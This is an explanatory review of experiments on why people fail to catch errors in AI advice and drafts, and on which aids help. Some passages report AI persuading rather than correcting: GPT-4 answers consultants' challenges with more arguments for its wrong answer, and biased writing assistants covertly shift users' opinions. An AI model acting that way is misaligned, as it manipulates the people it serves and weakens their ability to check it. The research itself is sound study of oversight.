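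On 18 other tasks in the same experiment, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more work, worked 25% faster and produced answers of more than 40% higher quality. The researchers had chosen the brand task because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result on that task shows how people respond to a plausible wrong conclusion, not how often they will encounter one. A current model might solve the brand task easily. The experiment also did not record which sentences of the AI answer each consultant kept.

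Steven Randazzo and colleagues later read the chat logs of more than 70 of the same consultants for *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025). Some consultants tried to check GPT-4's answers by pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing with its conclusion. The model often responded with more arguments and data in favour of its original answer. Questioning the model is therefore a poor substitute for going back to the interviews, because each reply gives the consultant more text to check and another push towards the same conclusion.

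Lawyers face a similar problem with outdated law. John and colleagues tested three AI systems on 60 disputes adapted from real cases, with the names and dates removed. Ten of the disputes depended mainly on a 2018 change to Indian contract law and related recent rulings. ChatGPT answered 70% of those ten correctly, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. On the 20 disputes about basic points, such as whether silence can accept an offer, accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%. A student who looked up the old rule behind a wrong answer would find a real rule with real cases, and would have to know that the law had changed to see the mistake. John and colleagues did not test whether students could spot such mistakes.

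### AI comments on a manuscript

Writing advice often can't be checked by looking up a fact. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, Wu (2026) ran an AI reviewing tool on 20 of his own team's computer architecture submissions, for which he also had human reviewers' comments. The tool gives each paper to several AI reviewers with different specialities, then groups similar comments. Wu used an AI model to assess which of the human reviewers' concerns the tool had also raised.

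| | 4 AI reviewers | 10 AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human concerns that the tool also raised | 72% | 85% |
| AI comments per paper | 38 | 94 |
| AI comments that matched no human concern | 9 | 29 |

With ten AI reviewers, the tool raised 139 of the 145 concerns that human reviewers had rated as major, but only 41% of the minor ones. Between 4 and 54 comments per paper matched no human concern. Going from four AI reviewers to ten improved coverage somewhat, but it gave the author 56 more comments to read, about 20 of which matched no human concern.

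Wu calls the unmatched comments false alarms but warns that many may be valid. Human reviewers overlook things and don't write down everything they notice. A matched comment can also be wrong, since a human reviewer may have made the same mistake. The matching was also generous, counting comments that approached a human concern from a related angle. Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the reviews and judged the matches. The 85% therefore measures overlap with human reviewers, and the 29 unmatched comments per paper are not a count of errors.

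The tool does some of the sorting by ranking a group of comments higher when more of its AI reviewers agree and when they rate the problem as more serious. Authors who read only the first ten groups would see 56% of the human concerns that the tool had found, compared with 28% if the groups were in random order. The tool's seriousness ratings need some discounting, though, because when the AI and human reviewers disagreed about how serious a shared concern was, the AI gave the higher rating 233 times and the lower one 99 times.

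Wu did not test whether authors can pick out the useful comments, so this is still unclear. He cites pilots at two 2026 conferences, ICML and STOC, which offered authors AI feedback before they submitted. About 92% of participants found the feedback helpful, and 35% of authors with theory papers reported gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who spent that long on a fix had probably confirmed that the gap was real, so they recognised some good comments. The figures don't show how many bad comments authors followed or how many good ones they dismissed.

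Researchers could compare experts' verdicts with what the authors did, as with code review comments, but experts would find it harder to agree on the verdicts. Two experts can agree that a reference doesn't exist and still disagree about whether a paper needs another experiment. Authors also have a personal reason to reject criticism, especially when acting on it would take months.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

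Suggestions that appear while someone is writing can also change the standard that person uses to judge them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some participants had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards it.

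The survey result is the more worrying of the two because participants' opinions had also shifted. People may accept a sentence they disagree with because typing their own takes longer, and that need not affect what they believe.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same effect on other subjects, including the death penalty and fracking, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced. Suggestions that appeared during writing had more effect than similar arguments shown as ordinary text, so the arguments alone can't explain the shift. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

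A catch rate makes little sense here, because a one-sided sentence about the death penalty need not contain anything false. A writer could check every fact in the essay, find nothing to correct, and still hold a different opinion from the one they would have reached alone. Asking the writer afterwards whether the essay reflects their views won't reveal the change, because their views will probably have shifted to match the essay.

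## Why do people miss errors they could have caught?

A writer whose opinion has shifted to match the draft has no reason to object to it, but most missed errors have more ordinary causes. A doctor who approves the knee reply with the wrong dose may not know the daily limit for acetaminophen, or may know it and not apply it to that sentence. A reference book would help if the doctor doesn't know the limit, but a doctor who does know it needs a reason to stop and add up the doses.

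A reviewer who knows enough to catch an error can still miss it at several points. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) divides the process into doubting an answer, checking it, finding the error and acting on the result. All 18 studies it classifies examine whether people relied on the AI answer, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. Researchers therefore usually have to infer the cause of a miss from the final decision. For example, the developers who stayed with the lines mentioned in ChatGPT's review may never have looked at the faulty code.

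A few experiments isolate a cause by giving people the knowledge they lack or by changing one feature of the task. These experiments use single figures, grades or short answers, so they are better evidence of why people accept a wrong item than of how people search a long draft.

### Missing knowledge and missing checks

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each of ten screens showed an emissions table and one figure, such as the company's emissions from purchased electricity in 2020. Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers chose the figures themselves and modeled the errors on ones that language models had made in earlier work.

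| Type of error | What a participant had to do | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | Compare the figure with the table | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | Find the right cell in the table | about 77% |
| Figure that broke a definition | Understand the rules for what counts | 31% |

Catching the first two types took no expertise, because the right figure was on the same screen. Participants still missed about a fifth of them, mostly because they failed to check. The third type is harder to classify, because participants could see the rules on every screen but still had to understand them. Each type appeared in only a few tables, so the rates also depend on how confusing those tables were.

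Lack of knowledge also caused false alarms. Only 21% of participants accepted one figure that was correct because of a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. A reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge could similarly delete a correct sentence from a clinical note. Experience presumably helps with such items, as it did for the radiologists who rated mammograms.

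Participants spent about as long on wrong suggested figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). But no comparison group read the tables without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

### Effort, payment and attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues also varied three features of the task at random. Half the participants saw three correct figures at the start, and the other half saw three wrong ones. This made no measurable difference to how they judged the remaining seven, and neither did offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants.

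The third change did have an effect. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to type in the right one. Those with the extra work rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors. *Bias in the Loop* presents this in its abstract as a failure of review. But these participants also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants, accuracy did not change reliably. The extra work therefore mainly made participants more willing to accept figures, whether right or wrong.

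That shift could still be dangerous where a missed error matters more than a false alarm. A doctor can sign an AI-drafted note with one click, but correcting it means finding the passage, working out what it should say and typing the change. Beck and colleagues suggest giving the two jobs to different people, so that the person who flags an error does not have to fix it. That would remove the incentive to let errors pass, but it would also take a second person's time.

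Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also raised more false alarms. The researchers measured these attitudes rather than changing them, so something else about the sceptical participants may explain the result.

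The experiment also rewarded scepticism, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. If one reviewer's rejection rate is five percentage points higher than a colleague's for both correct and incorrect items, the stricter reviewer is 0.7 points more accurate when four items in seven are wrong, but 4.5 points less accurate when one in twenty is wrong. A hospital that picked sceptics to review a mostly reliable AI scribe might catch more errors, but it would probably also lose more correct text.

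Payment may work better when people can see how much money their mistakes lose them. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people solved reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly made accurate on some puzzles and wrong on others. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a version with 450 participants. Half of them could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, while the others rejected 20%.

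Shaw and Nave's experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Even with both, participants accepted more than half of the faulty advice. Beck's participants got no such feedback, and many may have thought they couldn't reach the top tenth.

### Teachers who already had the right answers

Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the teachers' errors in an experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, who saw four right answers, and 2 for the others, who saw only one. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade and the rest that an AI system had. Each teacher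 then gave their own grade.

A teacher who left the suggested grade unchanged would be three points away from the fair grade. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.4 points if it came from a colleague and 1.6 if it came from the AI system. Adjusted for the teachers' subject, region and background, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the average error with a colleague's suggestion. When the suggestion was too lenient, teachers were off by an average of 1.9 points with a colleague's suggestion and 1.8 with the AI system's, but this difference is not reliable.

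The AI label thus made teachers less willing to correct one kind of error, but it explains only a small part of what went wrong. Teachers who thought they were checking a colleague also stayed well over a point away from the "fair" grade, which they could have worked out by counting the correct answers. Most of the error probably came from seeing a suggested grade at all, which pulled teachers' own grades towards it whoever had proposed it. Some teachers may also have thought that certain answers deserved more credit than others, in which case the "fair" grade was not quite the right standard.

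In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou offers an explanation for why the label would matter only for harsh grades: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is mixed. A statistical analysis linked the label's effect to how able teachers thought the grader was, but on average teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one, even when it was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

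The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The estimates for some of the groups overlapped, so the results don't establish that these teachers are worse reviewers. But there was no sign that familiarity with technology protected them.

### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

A reviewer who doesn't know the answer can still prevent an error by realising this and looking it up. AI advice seems to make people less likely to realise that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

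The researchers chose the questions so that the AI system, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong. It missed nearly all of them, probably because people rarely write about such details online. Several newer models often answered most of the questions correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest. The results therefore show how people respond to wrong advice, not how often an AI system gives it.

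In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI system declined only 3%. Across all the groups that were not paid for accuracy, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Some of the people with AI must therefore have given a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

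The advice had this effect even when people did not ask for it. In the last experiment, the AI answer appeared automatically, and without payment, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. This setup is closer to that of a doctor who opens a message and finds a draft reply already written.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants were not sensibly delegating the questions to a reliable tool, because it was nearly always wrong. But participants couldn't know that the researchers had picked questions the tool would fail. Someone who has found chatbots useful for film trivia has a decent reason to accept an answer about a film. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers would drop as much if the advice were usually right.

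Paying people for correct answers partly tests that defence. The fourth experiment had 843 participants, some of whom earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Every question came with a reminder of these rules. The percentages in the last column are 100 minus the sum of the other two.

| | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
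|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The researchers had predicted that payment would do less to increase "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but the effect was similar with and without AI. With AI, paid participants also asked for advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. Payment did not improve accuracy without AI, so it probably helped by making people less willing to follow the advice. At least some unpaid participants must have had doubts about the advice that they ignored.

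Participants still did not doubt the AI nearly enough. Under the payment rules, the figures in the table imply that they lost an average of about 6 cents per question with AI and half a cent without it, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question.

Marking a claim to check later is a draft reviewer's equivalent of saying "I don't know." None of these experiments tested that, and the researchers did not record whether people looked up answers elsewhere. But a draft contains an answer to every question it raises, even when the reader can't judge that answer.

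### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also stop doubting when an AI system agrees with them, as the used-car buyers apparently did when two AI verdicts matched. Agreement is good evidence only if the AI system has information that the person doesn't.

Suppose a programmer has no idea whether a function works. A reassuring comment in the code triples the odds that it does, from 1:1 to 3:1. A strange-looking line then divides those odds by four, to 3:4, or a 43% chance. An AI reviewer that has read only the comment now says that the function looks fine. Its opinion adds nothing, but the programmer treats it as new evidence and triples the odds again, to 9:4. The chance now seems to be 69%, so the programmer approves code that is probably faulty.

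Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of it for decisions with two options. They write the worker's evidence as H and the AI system's as A, both as logarithms of odds, so that adding them is the same as multiplying the odds. A positive number favours one option and a negative number the other. A worker who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

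H + βA

where β is the worker's trust in the AI system, and a value of 1 means taking its evidence at face value. The share of the AI system's evidence that the worker already has is λ. AI advice can make such a worker less accurate than working alone if

λ > 1 − β/2

and the AI system is weak enough. With full trust, the danger starts when more than half of the AI system's evidence is old news to the worker. With half as much trust, it starts at 75%, so distrust gives some protection against double counting.

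The model predicts only modest harm in some plausible cases. For example, a worker might be right 75% of the time alone, trust the AI system fully and already have 90% of its evidence. The formulas imply that the AI system makes this worker less accurate if it is right less than about 73% of the time, but by at most about one percentage point. Double counting may matter more for particular errors, such as the one in the programming example, than for average accuracy.

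Kong and colleagues also applied their model to 2,199 answers by 315 online workers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They estimated an overlap of only 7% for one AI model and 13% for the other, far below the danger zone. They could rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but could not tell from the data how well workers allowed for it. These results therefore give little support to the idea that double counting explains many missed errors.

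Radiology provides better evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of what they already knew and gave the predictions too little weight overall. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, but extra information about the patients did.

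People and AI systems can also make the same mistake independently. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets and looked at cases where the AI system was wrong and one person working without advice disagreed with it. A second person, who had not seen the AI advice either, rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time, no better than chance. Some cases are misleading for everyone, and a reviewer who misses an error in such a case may have made the same one without seeing the AI's answer.

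### Turning down good advice

Reviewers also reject advice that would have helped them. In Gor, Sung and colleagues' *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. For some questions, the team agreed on an answer, then saw each AI system's answer, explanation and confidence score before giving a final answer. The questions were hard for both people and AI systems.

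The teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% after seeing the AI answers. They missed good AI help in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a correct answer because of wrong AI advice in 1.7%. Both error rates are low, so skilled people can judge advice well under some conditions. Committing to an answer first may have helped, and so may competing in teams on familiar material. The teams also judged one short answer at a time rather than a whole page.

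The rate of missed help rose sharply, to 64.5%, when one of the two AI systems confirmed a team's wrong answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The rate would also have risen if teams had counted the agreeing answer as new evidence, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

The same players sometimes trusted AI too much when they could not see its answer first. On another type of question, the AI teammates could answer on their own unless the team had muted them. Given the start of a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted that teammate for the rest of the game. In 73% of cases, teams muted a teammate later than they would have with perfect knowledge of its future answers.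 That is a demanding standard, but the result suggests that people don't have a fixed level of trust in AI.

Kong's online workers gave AI advice too little weight, by one estimate about a quarter of what it deserved. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they went with GPT-4o 70% of the time. If they had followed a simple rule based on their stated confidence and GPT-4o's record on each question, they would have gone with GPT-4o 92% of the time and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the same rule would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The workers could read that model's reasoning, which the rule did not take into account, so some of their resistance was probably good judgement.

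Berger and colleagues' datasets suggest that the remedy for rejecting good advice depends on the task. When trying to spot fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI system 87%, so accepting more of its advice would have helped them even if they had become no better at judging it. When judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI system 84%. These people were already about as willing to accept advice as they should have been, so they could have improved only by getting better at recognising which advice was wrong.

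## Do explanations, warnings and forced reflection help?

Designers can fairly easily get people to accept more AI advice, but helping them recognise which advice is wrong is harder, because something on the screen has to make a wrong item look different from a right one. They have tried giving reasons, adding warnings, marking doubtful passages and making people judge a case before they see the advice. Experiments on these aids often focus on whether people accept wrong advice less often, which can happen simply because they accept less advice overall.

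### Reasons that a reader can check

A reason helps readers sort good suggestions from bad if they can test it without trusting the AI system, and if the test comes out differently when the suggestion is wrong. Suppose the AI system adds a reason to the acetaminophen instruction in the knee reply. It could write that acetaminophen is gentler on the stomach than ibuprofen. That sounds competent, but it is true whether or not the dosing interval is right. It could instead write that 1,000 mg every four hours stays within the usual limit of 4,000 mg a day. A doctor who multiplies this out gets 6,000 mg and finds the error.

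*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can be harmful. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Si and colleagues found that help from a language model made people better at verifying claims, except when the model was convincingly wrong, which made them worse.

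*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations when people could easily check the evidence. The study showed 208 online workers an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, and half the verdicts were wrong. One claim, which the system judged false, was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. Some participants saw reasons for the verdict, such as a quotation saying that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. Others saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open two source documents on the same page. Participants then chose either to use the verdict or to "do more research".

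The discrimination and threshold figures below come from applying the earlier formulas to the published rates, with "do more research" counted as a rejection.

| | Verdict and score only | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
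| Acceptance threshold (a) | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Participants who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The three groups were almost equally good at telling good verdicts from bad ones, and the small differences in how often they used the verdicts could easily be chance. Participants who had explanations were far less likely to open all the documents. Reading less did them no harm in this experiment, but it might have if the explanations had misquoted the documents.

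Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled participants to evaluate the AI output successfully. Their experiment can't establish that, because every group had the documents, and participants still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. It does show that people will open evidence that is easy to reach. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources in earlier studies they cite. But participants who trusted the AI system more tended to use the documents less, though the correlation was fairly weak, so the people who most need the evidence may be less likely to use it.

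### Explanations for radiologists

The results of a radiology experiment seem at first more favorable to explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives ranges where the researchers reported separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations.

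| | Diagnosis only | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (first) diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Correct diagnosis followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Gain in accuracy over radiologists without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically reliable. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. Yet radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. The group with the reasoning also received better advice and followed correct advice slightly more often. These two differences probably explain much of its advantage over the group that saw only a diagnosis.

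The researchers checked for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still performed better after they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. But they found no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. This restriction excluded the cases where the choice of format mattered most. GPT-4 on its own outscored every group of radiologists.

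There is better evidence that the list of five diagnoses did harm. Radiologists who saw it followed most of its wrong first choices. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. The developers in Tufano's study similarly kept to the lines that ChatGPT's review had mentioned. But the list group may have faced a larger number of tempting errors. GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in seven cases with the list, and gave a wrong diagnosis in only four with step-by-step reasoning.

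Radiologists followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses that came with an incorrect step-by-step explanation and 90.8% of those with a correct one, so faulty reasoning did not deter them. They were right to follow these diagnoses and may have recognised them from the scan, but the experiment did not record whether they noticed the errors in the explanations. A radiologist who pasted the whole of an incorrect explanation into a report would have copied the error too.

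### Warnings

A warning is easy to add. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested one with 400 online workers, who answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. For some of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information.

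On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed good advice more often and bad advice less often than people who didn't, so they were better at telling the two apart. The reminder brought no such improvement on the jar task. The positive result comes from two questions, and it isn't obvious why a reminder to be careful would make people follow good advice more often. Final accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups on either task.

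Bo and colleagues scored participants by dividing the share of good advice they followed by the share of bad advice they followed. This ratio can rise when people merely become stricter. Someone who follows 84% of good advice and 50% of bad advice has a ratio of 1.7, while someone who follows 50% and 16% has a ratio of 3.1, yet both distinguish good advice from bad about equally well (d' is about 1). This problem does not undermine the reminder result, but only because participants given the reminder followed more of the good advice and less of the bad.

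Other warnings have helped less, including the word "Verify" in Skitka's flight simulator. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of its false claims on their reasoning. Longer training does not guarantee protection either, since Qazi's AI-trained physicians still did worse with flawed advice. A general warning applies equally to every sentence in a draft, so it gives the reader no reason to doubt the dosing interval more than the appointment date. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

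### Marks on doubtful passages

Unlike a general warning, highlighting can point people to particular words. Its value depends on how the software chooses them. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token (a word or piece of a word) from candidates with different probabilities. Software can highlight the low-probability tokens, but some of these will be correct. For example, a new variable name may have a low probability simply because many other names would work just as well. This method can also miss mistakes, because the model may give them a high probability.

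*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers. Each programmer had ten minutes to repair each of three short programs written by Codex, a 2022 model. One program had no highlights, one had low-probability tokens highlighted, and one had highlights on tokens that other programmers had usually changed.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens that others had changed |
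|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens edited or removed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens edited or removed | 21% | 19% | 13% |

Highlighting tokens by probability did not help programmers. They edited the highlighted tokens slightly more often than the rest, but some of those tokens were real errors, which they would have edited anyway. Programmers worked faster and made better-targeted changes with highlights based on other people's edits than with probability highlights. The differences in tests passed were not statistically reliable, but with 30 people the experiment could have missed a useful improvement.

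The successful highlights came close to being an answer key. The researchers had six other programmers repair each of the same programs and marked what at least four of them had changed, which nobody could do for new code. Even these highlights still missed a bug in one program, which was supposed to convert numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. The only highlight was on that zero. Deleting it made the program pass every test, but it still failed in one unusual case that neither the tests nor the highlight covered.

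*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of marking long prose answers. Its system, also called U-Lens, picks out specific phrases, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. The other display labelled each sentence with low, medium or high support. Eighteen people used both displays and had to choose five items to check in each answer. With U-Lens, they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and wasted an average of 0.13 checks on passages without errors, down from 1.75. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but that difference was not statistically reliable. U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check, but there is less evidence that it helped them judge those items correctly.

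Mei and colleagues scored only the items that people chose to check, so they didn't measure the errors that remained elsewhere. Several participants worried about such errors. One said of a possible error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring uncertainty in individual passages, also warns that readers of partly highlighted text may assume that someone has checked the rest. Many such methods generate several answers to the same question and look for disagreement. If a model wrongly writes "every four hours" each time, these methods find no disagreement and leave the wrong dose unmarked.

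Whether highlighting pays depends on how many errors it misses. If the software marks a share m of the errors, and the reader catches a share k of the marked errors and u of the unmarked ones, the overall catch rate is

mk + (1 − m)u

Suppose a reader would catch 50% of errors in plain text. With highlighting, the same reader catches 90% of the marked errors but only 20% of the others, because they no longer read the unmarked text closely. The software then has to mark at least 43% of the errors for the reader to catch as many as they would without highlighting. These numbers are invented, but researchers could estimate the real ones by planting errors in both marked and unmarked text.

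### Confidence scores and the nudge trial

People respond to confidence scores even when the scores are unrelated to accuracy. In Warren's fact-checking experiment, participants used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty scores and 46.5% of those with low ones. The researchers had chosen the claims so that correct verdicts were no more likely than incorrect ones to have high scores. Participants couldn't have known that, and following confidence scores is sensible if they usually track accuracy.

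A trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences tests whether information about the AI's reliability helps physicians who use ChatGPT-5.1. The physicians judge six written cases. Some see only the AI recommendations, while others are also told how accurate the system usually is and see a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, a summary of the trial's registration, gives a planned enrolment of 50 physicians, each with at least ten hours of AI training, but reports no results.

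The usual accuracy is the same number for every case, so it can only make physicians more or less willing to accept advice in general. The colours vary from case to case and could help physicians tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, provided the colours match the system's actual errors. Because the same physicians receive both signals, comparing the two groups can't separate the signals' effects. The trial mainly tests whether the signals reduce uncritical acceptance of incorrect recommendations, but the results for correct recommendations will also matter.

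### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or pause to consider another diagnosis before settling on one. With AI advice, the usual version makes people commit to their own answer before they see the system's. This is meant to give them something to compare the advice with, so that they notice a disagreement.

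*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an early experiment in which making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, which makes them hard to keep in daily use.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. In another study it cites, a partial AI solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but a complete solution worked better, perhaps because it gave people more steps to check.

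Bo and colleagues tried a related method, in which participants saw GPT-4o's argument for an answer but had to work out the answer themselves. They resisted bad advice better on both tasks, but took significantly longer, and on the jars they made less use of good advice by one of the three measures. On the logic questions, they seemed to rely less on both good and bad advice, although the drop for good advice was not statistically reliable. So hiding the answer seems to have made participants less willing to accept advice in general, more than it helped them tell good advice from bad.

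### The heart-sound experiment

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of judging first in medicine (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). In their study, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last.

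Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI system alone. In the later blocks they did better than the system, but worse than the judge-first group had done before seeing the advice. The judge-first group's initial answers did not get worse over time, so the bad advice led people to abandon correct answers. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable, while 18 said so when asked directly.

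Judging first did not help. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%. Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so these figures measure only how often each group caught wrong recommendations and can't show whether people could tell good ones from bad. They also don't establish that judging first does harm. Schlicker and colleagues found that the difference between the groups changed reliably across the four blocks, but a gap of this size in the last block alone could still be chance (p is about 0.09, estimated from the published spread of scores).

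The stated accuracy may explain why answering independently first gave so little protection. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the system is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, one of them must be right. The chance that the system is right and the physician wrong is 0.96 × 0.20, or 19.2%. The chance of the reverse is 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2%. A physician who believes the 96% figure should therefore defer, because the system is six times as likely to be right. Participants' confidence in their initial answers did fall sooner than their trust in the system. An accuracy figure like the one in the Lahore trial could mislead physicians in the same way if the system became less accurate and nobody updated the figure.

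The experiment has several other limits. Although Schlicker and colleagues call the participants physicians, 37.5% were final-year medical students and only 23% were experienced doctors. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the wrong advice. A real system's accuracy would rarely fall from 90% to 0% within 40 patients.

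The participants were also judging each answer as a whole, with only two possible answers. Before opening a long draft, a doctor could spend half a minute noting what the reply must cover. For the patient with the sore knee, the note might read "dose, warning signs, warfarin". Having written "warfarin", the doctor would have a reason to look for the ibuprofen warning that the AI system left out. Researchers could test this by deleting important advice from some drafts and comparing how often doctors restore it with and without such a note.

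## Does a second AI help people find the first one's errors?

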